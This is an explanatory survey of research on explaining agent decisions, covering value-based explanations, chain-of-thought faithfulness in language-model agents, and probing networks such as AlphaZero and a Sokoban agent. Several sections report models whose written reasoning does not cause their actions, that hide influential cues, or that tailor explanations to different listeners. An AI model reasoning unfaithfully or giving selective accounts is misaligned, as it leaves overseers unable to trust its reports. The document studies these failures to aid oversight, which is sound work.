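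### What people made of these explanations

Two earlier surveys found that people like explanations with valuings. In the first, which Winikoff and colleagues describe, 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of the coffee choice. They preferred the two that gave specific comparisons or combined valuings with beliefs. The vague "This is the best possible coffee available" generally came last, except among people who had seen the agent go to the shop, for whom it was a good explanation.

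Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. Participants ranked five explanations made from different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and *links*, which are statements such as "I needed to buy a ticket so that you could take the bus". They preferred the explanation that combined beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link reduced the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

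These results concern how plausible the explanations seemed to participants. In one explanation, SAM says that it believes speed matters most to the user and that the bus is the quickest way home. Participants had no way to know whether SAM had compared journey times, so an invented valuing would have seemed just as plausible.

The 2026 evaluation compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Winikoff received 161 responses from people recruited online. He excluded 30 people who had failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104 in three groups of about 35. Everyone read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They rated their trust in each system and said whether it had done the right thing in each scenario.

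People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the robot (p = 0.009), and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, where the median was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

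People who compared the two kinds of explanation preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. The contrastive explanations sometimes answered a question that nobody would have asked. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, it explained, "I did this because I have a spatula". The program was contrasting this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. When the drone flew towards a charging station because its battery was low, it explained that it was not already charging because it had not arrived yet, but left out the low battery.

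In two of the drone scenarios, the full explanations mentioned guiding a responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. This error may have made them seem worse than correct full explanations would have seemed.

None of the explanations in this study contained a valuing, so the study can't confirm or contradict the surveys' finding about values. All six actions were also sensible, which makes higher trust look like a success, but the study doesn't show whether the same explanations would lead people to trust a system that had made a mistake.

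### Weighing duties with arguments

Another approach treats a decision as a dispute between arguments for different actions. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, apply it to a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot scores each action on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong satisfaction. In their example, the robot is fully charged and has reminded a patient to take some medicine, but the patient has refused. These are the scores for the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, leaving out three duties on which all four score zero:

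| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will tell an overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tell the overseer now | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions using ten clauses that a program learned from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions, instead of just adding up each row. One clause in effect ranks an action above another if it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm and no more than 2 points lower on doing good. (The clause's limits on two other duties make no difference here.) Warning the patient scores 2 points higher than charging on preventing harm and the same on doing good, so warning is better. Another clause favours warning over telling the overseer immediately, because warning shows more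 respect for the patient's autonomy.

The explanation presents these comparisons as arguments. The scores for charging support an argument to charge, but the harm clause and the scores for warning together form an argument that defeats it. Nothing defeats the argument for warning. A carer would learn that the robot gave up some readiness and some of the patient's autonomy to prevent harm. Doing good does not affect the comparison with charging, because both actions score −1 on it.

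Liao and colleagues prove that these arguments justify exactly the actions the robot itself would choose. The arguments use the same scores and clauses as the decision, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than a match in choices alone. But the explanation starts from the scores, which a decision tree assigns based on examples from the project's ethicist. It doesn't show why a warning counts as +1 for preventing harm. Liao and colleagues also leave linking each clause to its source cases for future work. If the ethicist had misjudged a case, the carer would see a valid argument with a bad premise.

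### Choosing which reasons to mention

A complete explanation can reveal private information. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, give the example of Bella, who goes without a mask at the office during a pandemic because the surroundings are safe and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions only that the surroundings are safe.

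Exanna gives software agents discretion over which facts to reveal when they explain their decisions. An agent first learns rules for when to wear a mask and collects the facts behind its decision. It then removes any private fact that has no connection to its own values or the listener's. The listener updates its beliefs and accepts the explanation if it would have made the same decision in the other agent's place.

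Tzeng and colleagues tested Exanna in a simulated society of 200 agents, half of which valued only health and half only freedom. They compared it with two other societies, one whose agents shared everything they knew and one whose agents shared their complete decision rules. Exanna agents withheld about 25% of their private facts, while the others withheld almost none. Listeners accepted 60% of the Exanna agents' explanations and 58% of those in each of the other societies. Exanna agents also had a higher average payoff (0.70, against 0.62 and 0.59), which included other agents' reactions to their behaviour.

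No people took part in the study. The higher payoff may come from a change in the agents' behaviour rather than from better explanations. Exanna agents met more disapproval at first, then learned to act against their own goals more often, and other agents may have reacted better as a result.

Leaving out a reason isn't always misleading. If Bella would have gone without a mask even if she had no eczema, "it's safe here" gives Alice the reason that mattered. If Bella would have worn one if not for her eczema, the statement is true but hides the deciding reason. Exanna's rule doesn't distinguish these cases, because it keeps or removes a fact based on whose values it concerns, regardless of whether the agent would have acted differently without it.

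An omission can also affect the listener's decisions. Tzeng and colleagues mention that when two freedom-minded agents meet, the one giving the explanation will leave out the risk of infection. The listener might want to know about that risk even if it cares most about freedom. It would be reasonable to let an agent keep a medical condition private, but not a danger to the listener. An overseer would also need access to the full list of reasons, since an agent that adapts its explanations to each listener could give two people different accounts of the same action.

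### Values as parts of a learned reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no goal-plan tree, so explanations of its actions usually rely on reward decomposition, with one type of reward for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the *grounding* of a value from a *value system*. The grounding is what the value means in a particular setting, where sustainability might be measured by fuel use, for example. The value system is how much each value counts for a particular person or agent. A single reward function mixes the two together.

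In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer route by highway. Efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway even though it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight. The subtraction behind reward bars shows that the highway loses 0.6 points on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. The driver accepted a slightly longer trip because it saved a lot of fuel. An explanation that named only the driver's most important value would be wrong, because efficiency favors the other route.

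Some systems rank values in a strict order instead of weighting them. If efficiency came first, the driver would go through the city, and "efficiency comes first" would fully explain the choice. A strict order is easier to explain, but it doesn't allow a large gain in one value to make up for a small loss in another. Weights allow this but are easy to misread, because they depend on the units. If we measured time in units a tenth as long, the efficiency figures would be ten times larger, and the weight on efficiency would have to drop from 2 to 0.2 to produce the same choices. Efficiency would then appear to matter a fifth as much as sustainability, although the driver's preferences had not changed.

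Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both the grounding and the value system from examples. A neural network learns a reward for each value as the grounding, using comparisons between pairs of runs, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. A second program then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the value system, meaning the weight an agent gives each value. Because the value rewards are already fixed, this program has fewer possible answers to search than if it had to learn a whole reward function.

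They tested the method on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network and on simulated firefighters who balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what. The learned groundings ranked pairs of runs correctly 100% of the time for the drivers and at least 98.7% of the time for the firefighters. The driving task was easy because the network received fuel use, travel time and a measure of discomfort as inputs and only had to learn which one corresponded to which value. The method also assumes agents choose rationally, so it would attribute a real driver's habit of taking the highway to concern for the environment.

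*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups. Its method learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into clusters with similar priorities, and trains a policy to suit each cluster. Both papers supply the representation that a value-aware explanation needs. To produce the explanation itself, someone still has to turn the rewards and weights into a statement about a particular choice and check that the statement is true of the policy.

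### Did the value take part in the choice?

A value-aware explanation can be faithful only if the agent weighed the value it names and that value favoured the action. The driver weighed efficiency, but efficiency counted against taking the highway, so it can't explain that choice. If an explanation names only one value, it should name one that made a difference to the choice.

The condition may also seem too strict. Suppose the can-collecting robot's designers were worried about safety and gave it a rule against going near the stairs. The robot follows the rule without considering safety. "It avoids the stairs for safety" correctly explains why the rule exists, but not how the robot chose. Many trained policies are similar. Rewards based on a value shaped them during training, but the finished network doesn't calculate those rewards when it acts. Arguably, a value still plays a part in the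 choice if the policy responds to the things the value is about. For safety, that would mean the robot also keeps away from an open lift shaft. Explanations can fail this test, or pass it and still mislead, for three reasons.

**The reward may poorly represent the human value.** In the Shanghai simulation, roads with faster traffic have a higher comfort cost, so a driver who "chose the comfortable route" chose slower roads. A passenger who dislikes stop-and-go traffic might not find that route comfortable. The explanation is accurate about the calculation, because the reward called "comfort" did influence the choice, but it is misleading about the human value.

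In the group experiments, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learned the firefighters' values from a fixed set of comparisons. The learned rewards agreed with the simulated people about 86% of the time on each value, but policies trained on these imperfect rewards were incompetent. They then let the program request more comparisons of runs that its current policy produced. Agreement rose to 97% for professionalism and 95% for saving lives, and the policies offered nearly as good a range of trade-offs as policies trained on the true rewards. In a driving task, the improved method matched people's judgements about comfort only 75% of the time. The remedy is to ask people for more comparisons, especially in situations that the agent reaches.

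**The network may not have learned the value.** This failure is goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. Suppose the can-collecting robot loses a point whenever it disturbs someone at work, and during training people worked only at desks with the lamp on. If the robot learns to avoid lit lamps, an explanation based on the reward function will still attribute its detours to consideration for the staff. We could test for this by leaving a lamp on at an empty desk, asking someone to work at another desk with the lamp off, and seeing which desk the robot avoids.

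Changing the weights is a weaker test. The policies in the group experiments take the weights as an input, so an overseer could set the weight for one value to zero and see whether the behaviour changes. If it never does, the policy probably does not use that weight. But a change would not show that a robot had learned to detect people, because the robot that avoids lamps might also pass closer to desks when consideration has no weight. The remedy is again more varied training.

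**Someone may have added the value label after training.** If a company trained a car only to save time, it could still say that the car chooses routes for sustainability, and the claim would fit most trips because short routes often save both time and fuel. The claim would fail when the car had to choose between the city centre and the highway, because it would take the quicker route and burn more fuel. Winikoff's inferred valuings carry the same risk when the agent made no comparison. The car may still be working as intended, in which case the company should correct the explanation and leave the policy unchanged.

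## Beliefs and reasons that language-model agents write down before acting

Language-model agents can write their reasons before each action. For example, a robot run by a language model might write "The battery is low, so I should recharge" and then choose to recharge. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*. It can influence the agent's choice, unlike a label that a company adds to a finished car. Some agents also state a belief in a fixed format, such as a list of the cups that could still hide an object.

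It is tempting to assume that the text caused the action because it came first. But a language model produces its output piece by piece and computes each piece from everything before it, including the original input. When the robot picks its action, its input still contains the gauge and clock readings, along with the sentence it has just written. If *o* is what the agent observes, *z* is the text and *a* is the action, then

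$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

The first factor covers writing the text, and the second covers choosing the action. The second factor also depends on *o*, so the network can choose the action from the clock and ignore the text. It may have chosen the action before it began to write.

The early evidence came from models that answered questions. According to *Why2Speak*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can follow a biased cue in a question without mentioning it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that a model may give the same answer after researchers cut its reasoning short or corrupt it. Later work has mostly added to the doubt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that even models trained to reason at length don't always state what influenced them, and in 2026 Cox and colleagues reported that a model can encode its final answer before it writes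 any reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* cites other studies that found that unfaithful reasoning occurs in more natural settings and that many measures of faithfulness poorly detect whether the reasoning caused the answer.

### Reasoning that helps a car to drive

The same paper studies models that take in a camera image, write reasoning and then output a path for a car. It calls reasoning *functional* if it improves the driving, and points out that functional reasoning need not be faithful, because writing any text, whatever its content, might put a model into a more careful mode.

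The researchers first looked at Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. On 200 driving scenes, they compared a version from before reinforcement learning with one from after it. An annotator saw the image and both versions' reasoning, and judged whether the reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning matched the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the one a human driver took.

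Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had improved too, but it also improved when both versions misdescribed the scene and when the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. When the two versions wrote similar reasoning, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not that reasoning matched the scene. The paper calls the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right, since splitting 200 scenes into several categories leaves few in each. The comparison also doesn't test faithfulness directly, because a model that misreads a scene and acts on the misreading has written reasoning that is faithful but wrong.

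### Overwriting the text

To define faithfulness, the researchers ask what would happen if somebody changed the text. Their own model writes three steps before it acts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "yield, lane keeping". It then outputs 24 points that mark the car's path over the next six seconds. The reasoning is *mechanistically faithful* if, for every step *k* and every possible replacement *z′*,

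$$p\big(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z_k=z'_k),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\operatorname{E}_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K}\big[\,p(a\mid z_K)\,\big]$$

The left side is the model's choice of path after someone overwrites step *k* and leaves the camera image and earlier text in place. On the right side, the model writes the remaining steps from the altered text, and the path depends only on the last of them. For the two sides to match, the path must turn right when someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right". If the car goes straight because the image shows a straight road, the text did not determine the path.

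Taken literally, this test is too strict for any useful driving model to pass. "Lane keeping" doesn't specify which way the lane bends, so the model has to use the image again to draw the path. A fairer test would check whether the text determines the manoeuvre and allow the model to take the details from the image.

Overwriting text throughout training is impractical, so the researchers check five pairs for consistency instead: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. A piece of reasoning counts as consistent only if the second item in every pair fits the first. The researchers prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes if the judge makes no mistakes. Each step in such a model comes only from the step before, so everything in a later step must be traceable to the earlier ones.

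The proof assumes that each step also makes sense given the last. If a model always turned left after writing "turn right", its text would control its actions, but the model would still fail. An overseer would want to catch that model anyway, so the assumption does little harm in practice.

The reverse does not hold, as the paper says, because a written reason can pass every check without causing the action. The can-collecting robot goes home at four because of its clock, in an office where its battery always runs low at four. If it also learned to write "The battery is low, so I should recharge" each time, it would pass every check, since the gauge does read "low", the reason supports the decision, and the robot does go home. But if someone replaced the sentence with "The battery is full, so I should keep searching", the robot would still go home.

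### Rewarding a driving model for consistency

The researchers turned the five checks into a reward. They collected 40,000 examples of reasoning with a path. A quarter came from the driving model before reinforcement learning, and another quarter were annotated human drives. They added faults to the remaining half by swapping in a field from another drive or having a language model insert a contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every pair as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 of the examples, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

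A smaller model, Pinocchio, learned to reproduce these labels. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87% overall and lowest, at 78%, for judging whether the justification fitted the scene. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent, and its reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If all five are 90%, the reward is −0.53. If one drops to 1%, the reward falls to −5.03, so a model can't make up for one clear contradiction by doing well on the other pairs.

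The driving model trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, with one reward for an accurate path, one from Pinocchio and one for correct formatting. The table shows how it compared with other versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Average path error (metres) | Reasoning that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
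| Reward for reasoning like the reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Rewards for an accurate path and from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The paper reports faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, which are percentage-point differences in consistency between the last row of the table and the two rows above it. Pinocchio helped most with making the path fit the text, but the version rewarded for matching the reference reasoning described the scene accurately more often (76.9% of cases, against 69.2%). Gemini supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also marked the test, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts.

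A consistency score can expose contradictions between what a model writes and what it does, but it cannot show that the text produced the action. A model earns the same reward in Pinocchio whether it drives as it wrote or writes whatever fits the path it was going to take anyway.

One of the paper's other baselines comes closer to the definition. Training rewarded it when replacing its reasoning with reasoning for a different manoeuvre made its chosen path less likely. Its reasoning passed all five checks 43.9% of the time, about the same as the version rewarded only for its path. The consistency score can't show whether the swaps gave the text more control over the path.

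The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 scenes. Gemini judged whether each model's reasoning and path responded to the hazard and to each other. The Pinocchio-trained model did this fully in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. Changing the image is also a different test from changing the text, because a model could respond to the cyclist separately in its reasoning and its path.

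### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* tests written reasoning on a simpler choice. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak, perhaps to correct a mistake, or stay silent. The data contain about 173,000 decision points from 16,000 synthetic conversations. Speaking is right in only 13% of them, so an assistant that never spoke would be correct 87% of the time. To avoid rewarding constant silence, the paper uses *macro-F1*, the average of separate scores for speaking and silence, each of which accounts for missed cases and false alarms. An assistant that never spoke would get about 0.47, and a perfect one would get 1.

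The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that can run with or without a chain of thought. They also trained a direct classifier from it, which outputs only the decision.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
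| Direct classifier, no reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Direct classifier, made to reason | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model speaks almost every time. With reasoning it does much better, but it still misses more than half of the moments when it should speak. The direct classifier misses few of them but gives no reasons. The percentages imply that the test contained only 38 such moments, so the exact rates are uncertain. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. Its direct classifier scored 0.713, which fell to 0.562 when it was made to reason.

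The last two rows matter most to an overseer. Switching on the direct classifier's reasoning changes the model's decisions, so an overseer who does this to learn why the classifier spoke will read a description of a different policy.

### A reward for faithfulness that the format can earn

The *Why2Speak* researchers then tried to make the reasoning more faithful through reinforcement learning. The reward was

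$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,\big(1+0.3\,d\big)$$

where *d* is 1 if the decision changes when the reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. The thinking behind it is sensible. If the model reaches the same decision with half its reasoning missing, the missing half probably didn't matter.

The bonus had no measurable benefit. Two versions of the reward that included it gave macro-F1 scores of 0.549 and 0.500, compared with 0.520 for a model rewarded only for correct decisions and 0.536 before any reinforcement learning. Across repeated training runs, results varied more between runs with the same reward than between different rewards.

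A separate experiment on the original model suggests that this is because disrupting the reasoning pushes the model towards the way it behaves without any, which is to speak almost every time. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all of these changes were from silence to speaking. The effect of cutting the reasoning off is therefore not good evidence, on its own, that the reasoning matters.

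Suppose the model writes that nobody has made a mistake and decides to stay silent, and that it speaks if we cut this text short. Its decision to stay silent then earns the bonus. But different text might have earned the bonus too, because the interruption changed the decision. So a model can earn the bonus when its decision depends on the presence of reasoning but not on its content.

The content had some effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved the decision 12.6 percentage points more often than filler did. This gap is a better measure of whether the words matter, and the bonus did not increase it. The gap was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs without it. The researchers suggest that future rewards should control for content, perhaps by giving the bonus only when real reasoning affects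 the decision more than filler does.

The learning algorithm may also have limited what either reward could achieve. It has the model make the same decision eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. When all eight are wrong in the same way, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing. In the original runs, about 15 in 16 groups gave no learning signal. More varied attempts reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but the scores still didn't improve.

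### Beliefs that a simulator can check

It is hard to score a reason such as "the group has accepted the wrong deadline". A belief such as "the red cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4" is much easier, because a simulator can work out exactly what the evidence allows. Beliefs of this kind make it possible to separate three questions that are easy to run together:

- **Is the stated belief true?** Suppose an agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and not found the cylinder. "Cup 2 or cup 4" is then correct, and "cup 4" claims too much, even if the cylinder turns out to be there.
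- **Does the agent act on it?** An agent that writes "cup 2 or cup 4" and immediately answers "cup 4" has stated a correct belief and ignored it.
- **Is it what the agent internally represents?** The network may have settled on cup 4 and written "cup 2 or cup 4" only because it learned to write cautious lists.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that ignore what they write. The agents search for a hidden answer, and at each turn they either gather more evidence or commit to an answer. Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

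Rewarding the final answer reinforces a lucky guess as much as a careful search, and an agent that guesses between two cups is right half the time. Sin and colleagues instead reward each action according to the evidence. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so it can compute the exact probability of every possible answer after each observation. These probabilities are a belief in the formal sense that Kaelbling and colleagues use. A "teacher" program looks ahead from them to rate the possible actions, and the agent gets a higher reward for an action the teacher rates more highly. When the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting another cup scores about 0 and answering "cup 4" scores −7.42, regardless of where the cylinder actually is.

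The agent tries several versions of the same turn, and each version's weight in training is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If three versions lift a cup and one guesses, each lift gets a weight of +2.47 and the guess gets −7.42. Training then makes the lifts more likely and the guess less likely. The reward does not depend on the belief line, but the line is part of the turn, so training also makes the lines that accompany good actions more likely.

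The researchers trained three small vision-language models on seven kinds of game, including Minesweeper and the cups, and tested them on three benchmarks. HiddenGames contains new examples of the training games. The models did not train on the other two. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small moving window and has to find its target among several candidates. In RoboQuest, it works in a simulated kitchen, where it might weigh parcels to find the odd one out.

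Before training, the models often acted against their own belief lines. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the line still listed several answers, they committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the original models without belief lines.

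The beliefs themselves did not become reliably more accurate:

| Benchmark | Episodes answered with sufficient evidence | Belief lines that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% → 51% | 47–48% → 41–60% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% → 12% | 76–82% → 69–75% |
| RoboQuest | 36% → 74% | 72–84% → 78–86% |

The arrows show the change from before training to after it, and the ranges in the last column cover the three models. The agents improved mainly because they kept looking while what they had written did not yet settle the answer. Their individual steps were no more informative than before training.

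False beliefs matter more once an agent acts on its beliefs. The share of episodes in which the agent had enough evidence but still answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. In the cups task and similar games, the agent had already ruled out the true answer in its belief line in 85–97% of these errors. It had misread what it saw and then acted on its mistake. An overseer can at least find this kind of mistake by reading the belief line.

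Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding one of the models for accurate belief lines alone, but this did not teach it when to act. Its accuracy barely changed on HiddenGames (24.6%, against 24.5% for the untrained model with a belief line) and fell from 34.0% to 19.7% on RoboQuest.

These results show that the trained agents' actions usually agree with their belief lines, but not that the lines cause the actions. The agent also receives its full history of observations at every turn, so it could work out from them that two cups remain, write that down, and decide to lift another cup without using the line. To test whether the line affects the action, we could change it to "Possible: cup 4" without changing the observations and see whether the agent commits to cup 4.

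### Predictions that the next step can check

Most real tasks have no simulator that can calculate the right belief. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses predictions about the agent's next action, which can be checked once the agent acts. The agent repairs software. Before each action, it writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the next check will pass and whether the command will run cleanly, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. Running the command then shows whether the forecast was right.

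In the paper's example, an agent has to fix one failing test in a project with 242 tests. Changing a function's output would fix that test but break three other pieces of code that use the function. An agent that predicts this can choose a different repair before it breaks anything.

The reward for trusting is designed to discourage guesses. A correct trusted forecast earns α, a wrong one costs γ, and abstaining has a small fixed cost. Ge and colleagues set

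$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\,q^{*}}{1-q^{*}}$$

so that trusting pays on average only if the forecast is right with probability above *q\**. If *q\** were 0.8 and α were 1, a wrong forecast would cost 4. Trusting a forecast with a 90% chance of being right would then earn 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, while trusting one with a 70% chance would lose 0.5.

During reinforcement learning, the largest agent's forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% on steps where a check gave a clear result. The agent solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A matched agent trained without belief statements solved 51.0%, and one that wrote a memory of past steps instead solved 52.4%. About half of the 6.2-point gain over the agent without belief statements came from the statements and the training on forecasts. The rest came from using the checked forecasts to give credit to individual steps.

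The forecasts probably did improve, but the rise to 69% may overstate how much. The agent chooses which checks to run, and more of them pass as its repairs improve. An agent that always predicted "pass" would therefore become more accurate without getting any better at foreseeing the effects of its repairs.

ANTE also has an optional mode in which forecasts clearly affect the choice of action. When the agent abstains or predicts a failure, it writes three alternative actions, each with its own forecast. A rule gives each candidate 3 points for a predicted pass, 1 if no result is expected and 0 for a predicted failure, plus 1 for a clean run, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. On these steps, "it chose this repair because it predicted that the test would pass" is a faithful explanation of the selection, but it doesn't explain why the network made that prediction. The mode raised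 the largest agent's score only slightly, to 57.8%, while a medium-sized agent gained 2.4 points.

Ge and colleagues leave the summary sentence out of the reinforcement learning because it can't be checked. An overseer who wants to know what the agent believes about the code would naturally read that sentence first, and might trust it too much because the forecast beside it has a good record.

### What the network had settled before it wrote

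Researchers have to look inside the network to check whether a statement matches what it represents, because simulators and test runs cannot show this. *Why2Speak* tried to predict the reasoning model's decision from its internal numbers before it had written anything, and did little better than a program that saw only the words of the conversation. By the end of the reasoning, the predictions were almost perfect. This suggests that the model usually did not decide first and invent reasons afterwards, although longer conversations showed some earlier sign of the decision. The model's stated reason for speaking is harder to verify. The network's internal state matched that reason more closely after the model had written it than before, but by then the text was part of the network's input, so the closer match may only mean that the network was representing what it had written.

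## Reading beliefs from a network's internal state

The *Why2Speak* researchers predicted a model's decision from its internal numbers by training a *probe*. A probe is a small model that predicts a fact about the world, or about what an agent will do next, from a larger network's *activation*, the list of numbers the network computes at one layer while it processes an input. For a yes-or-no fact, the usual probe is

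$$\hat c=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b)$$

Here **z** is the activation, **w** weights each number in it, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers record activations in many situations where they know the answer, adjust **w** and *b* until the predictions fit, leaving the network unchanged, and then test the probe on new situations. They keep the probe simple because a large one could compute the answer itself.

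Suppose a probe can tell from the can-collecting robot's activations whether the floor is carpeted. This is unsurprising, because the robot's camera records the floor. But if the robot behaves the same way on carpet and tile, the information does not affect its choices. To test whether the robot uses the information, researchers can add **w** to the activation, which pushes the network towards representing carpet, and watch whether the robot acts differently.

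Even when an edit to a network's internal state changes behavior as expected, the label for what was edited can be wrong. Suppose an office robot's battery always runs low at four o'clock, but the robot ignores its gauge and its network tracks the time instead. A probe for "low battery" would work perfectly, and adding the probe's weights to the network's internal state would probably send the robot home. The network does use the information the probe found, but that information is "four o'clock". Only a test that separates the time from the battery level, such as one where the battery runs low at noon, would reveal the mistake.

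### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its network. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others were scores that the conventional chess program Stockfish computes, such as how serious the threats on the board are. The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, in versions of the network saved throughout training.

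Probes could read many of the concepts from the network's activations. For most of these concepts, accuracy was low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of its 20 layers and then levelled off. Probes given only the board, or the activations of an untrained network, were much less accurate, so the trained network had computed something that made the concepts easier to read.

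One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In the 12 positions where it most overestimated White's score, White could take Black's queen. The network may already have accounted for the capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs find correlations, not causes. They also studied only the network. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so it does not always play the move its network rates highest.

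*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, uses a control to help show how much of a probe's success to credit to the network. The researchers trained a second set of probes on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, then subtracted the accuracy of these probes from that of the probes trained on real boards. If a probe scored 90% on real boards and 85% on shuffled ones, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that the network had learned the concept.

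Probes can also miss the concepts that matter most to an agent, because researchers choose which concepts to test for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move.

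### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent uses the information in its internal state, as well as whether the information is there. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Nobody gave the agent a world model or a planning procedure. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent updates this memory three times before each move.

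The researchers guessed that the agent might plan square by square. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both depend on future moves, so the researchers could label them only after the agent had finished the level. Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than probes trained on the board.

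The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then switched to a longer one that would. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it could move, the plans shown by the arrows became steadily more accurate.

A belief map gives a similar forecast, but someone has to build it while the agent trains. Bush and colleagues read their forecast from a network that had already been trained, which Yau and colleagues' impossibility proof did not rule out.

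To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited its memory at particular squares by adding the probe's weights for the prediction they wanted:

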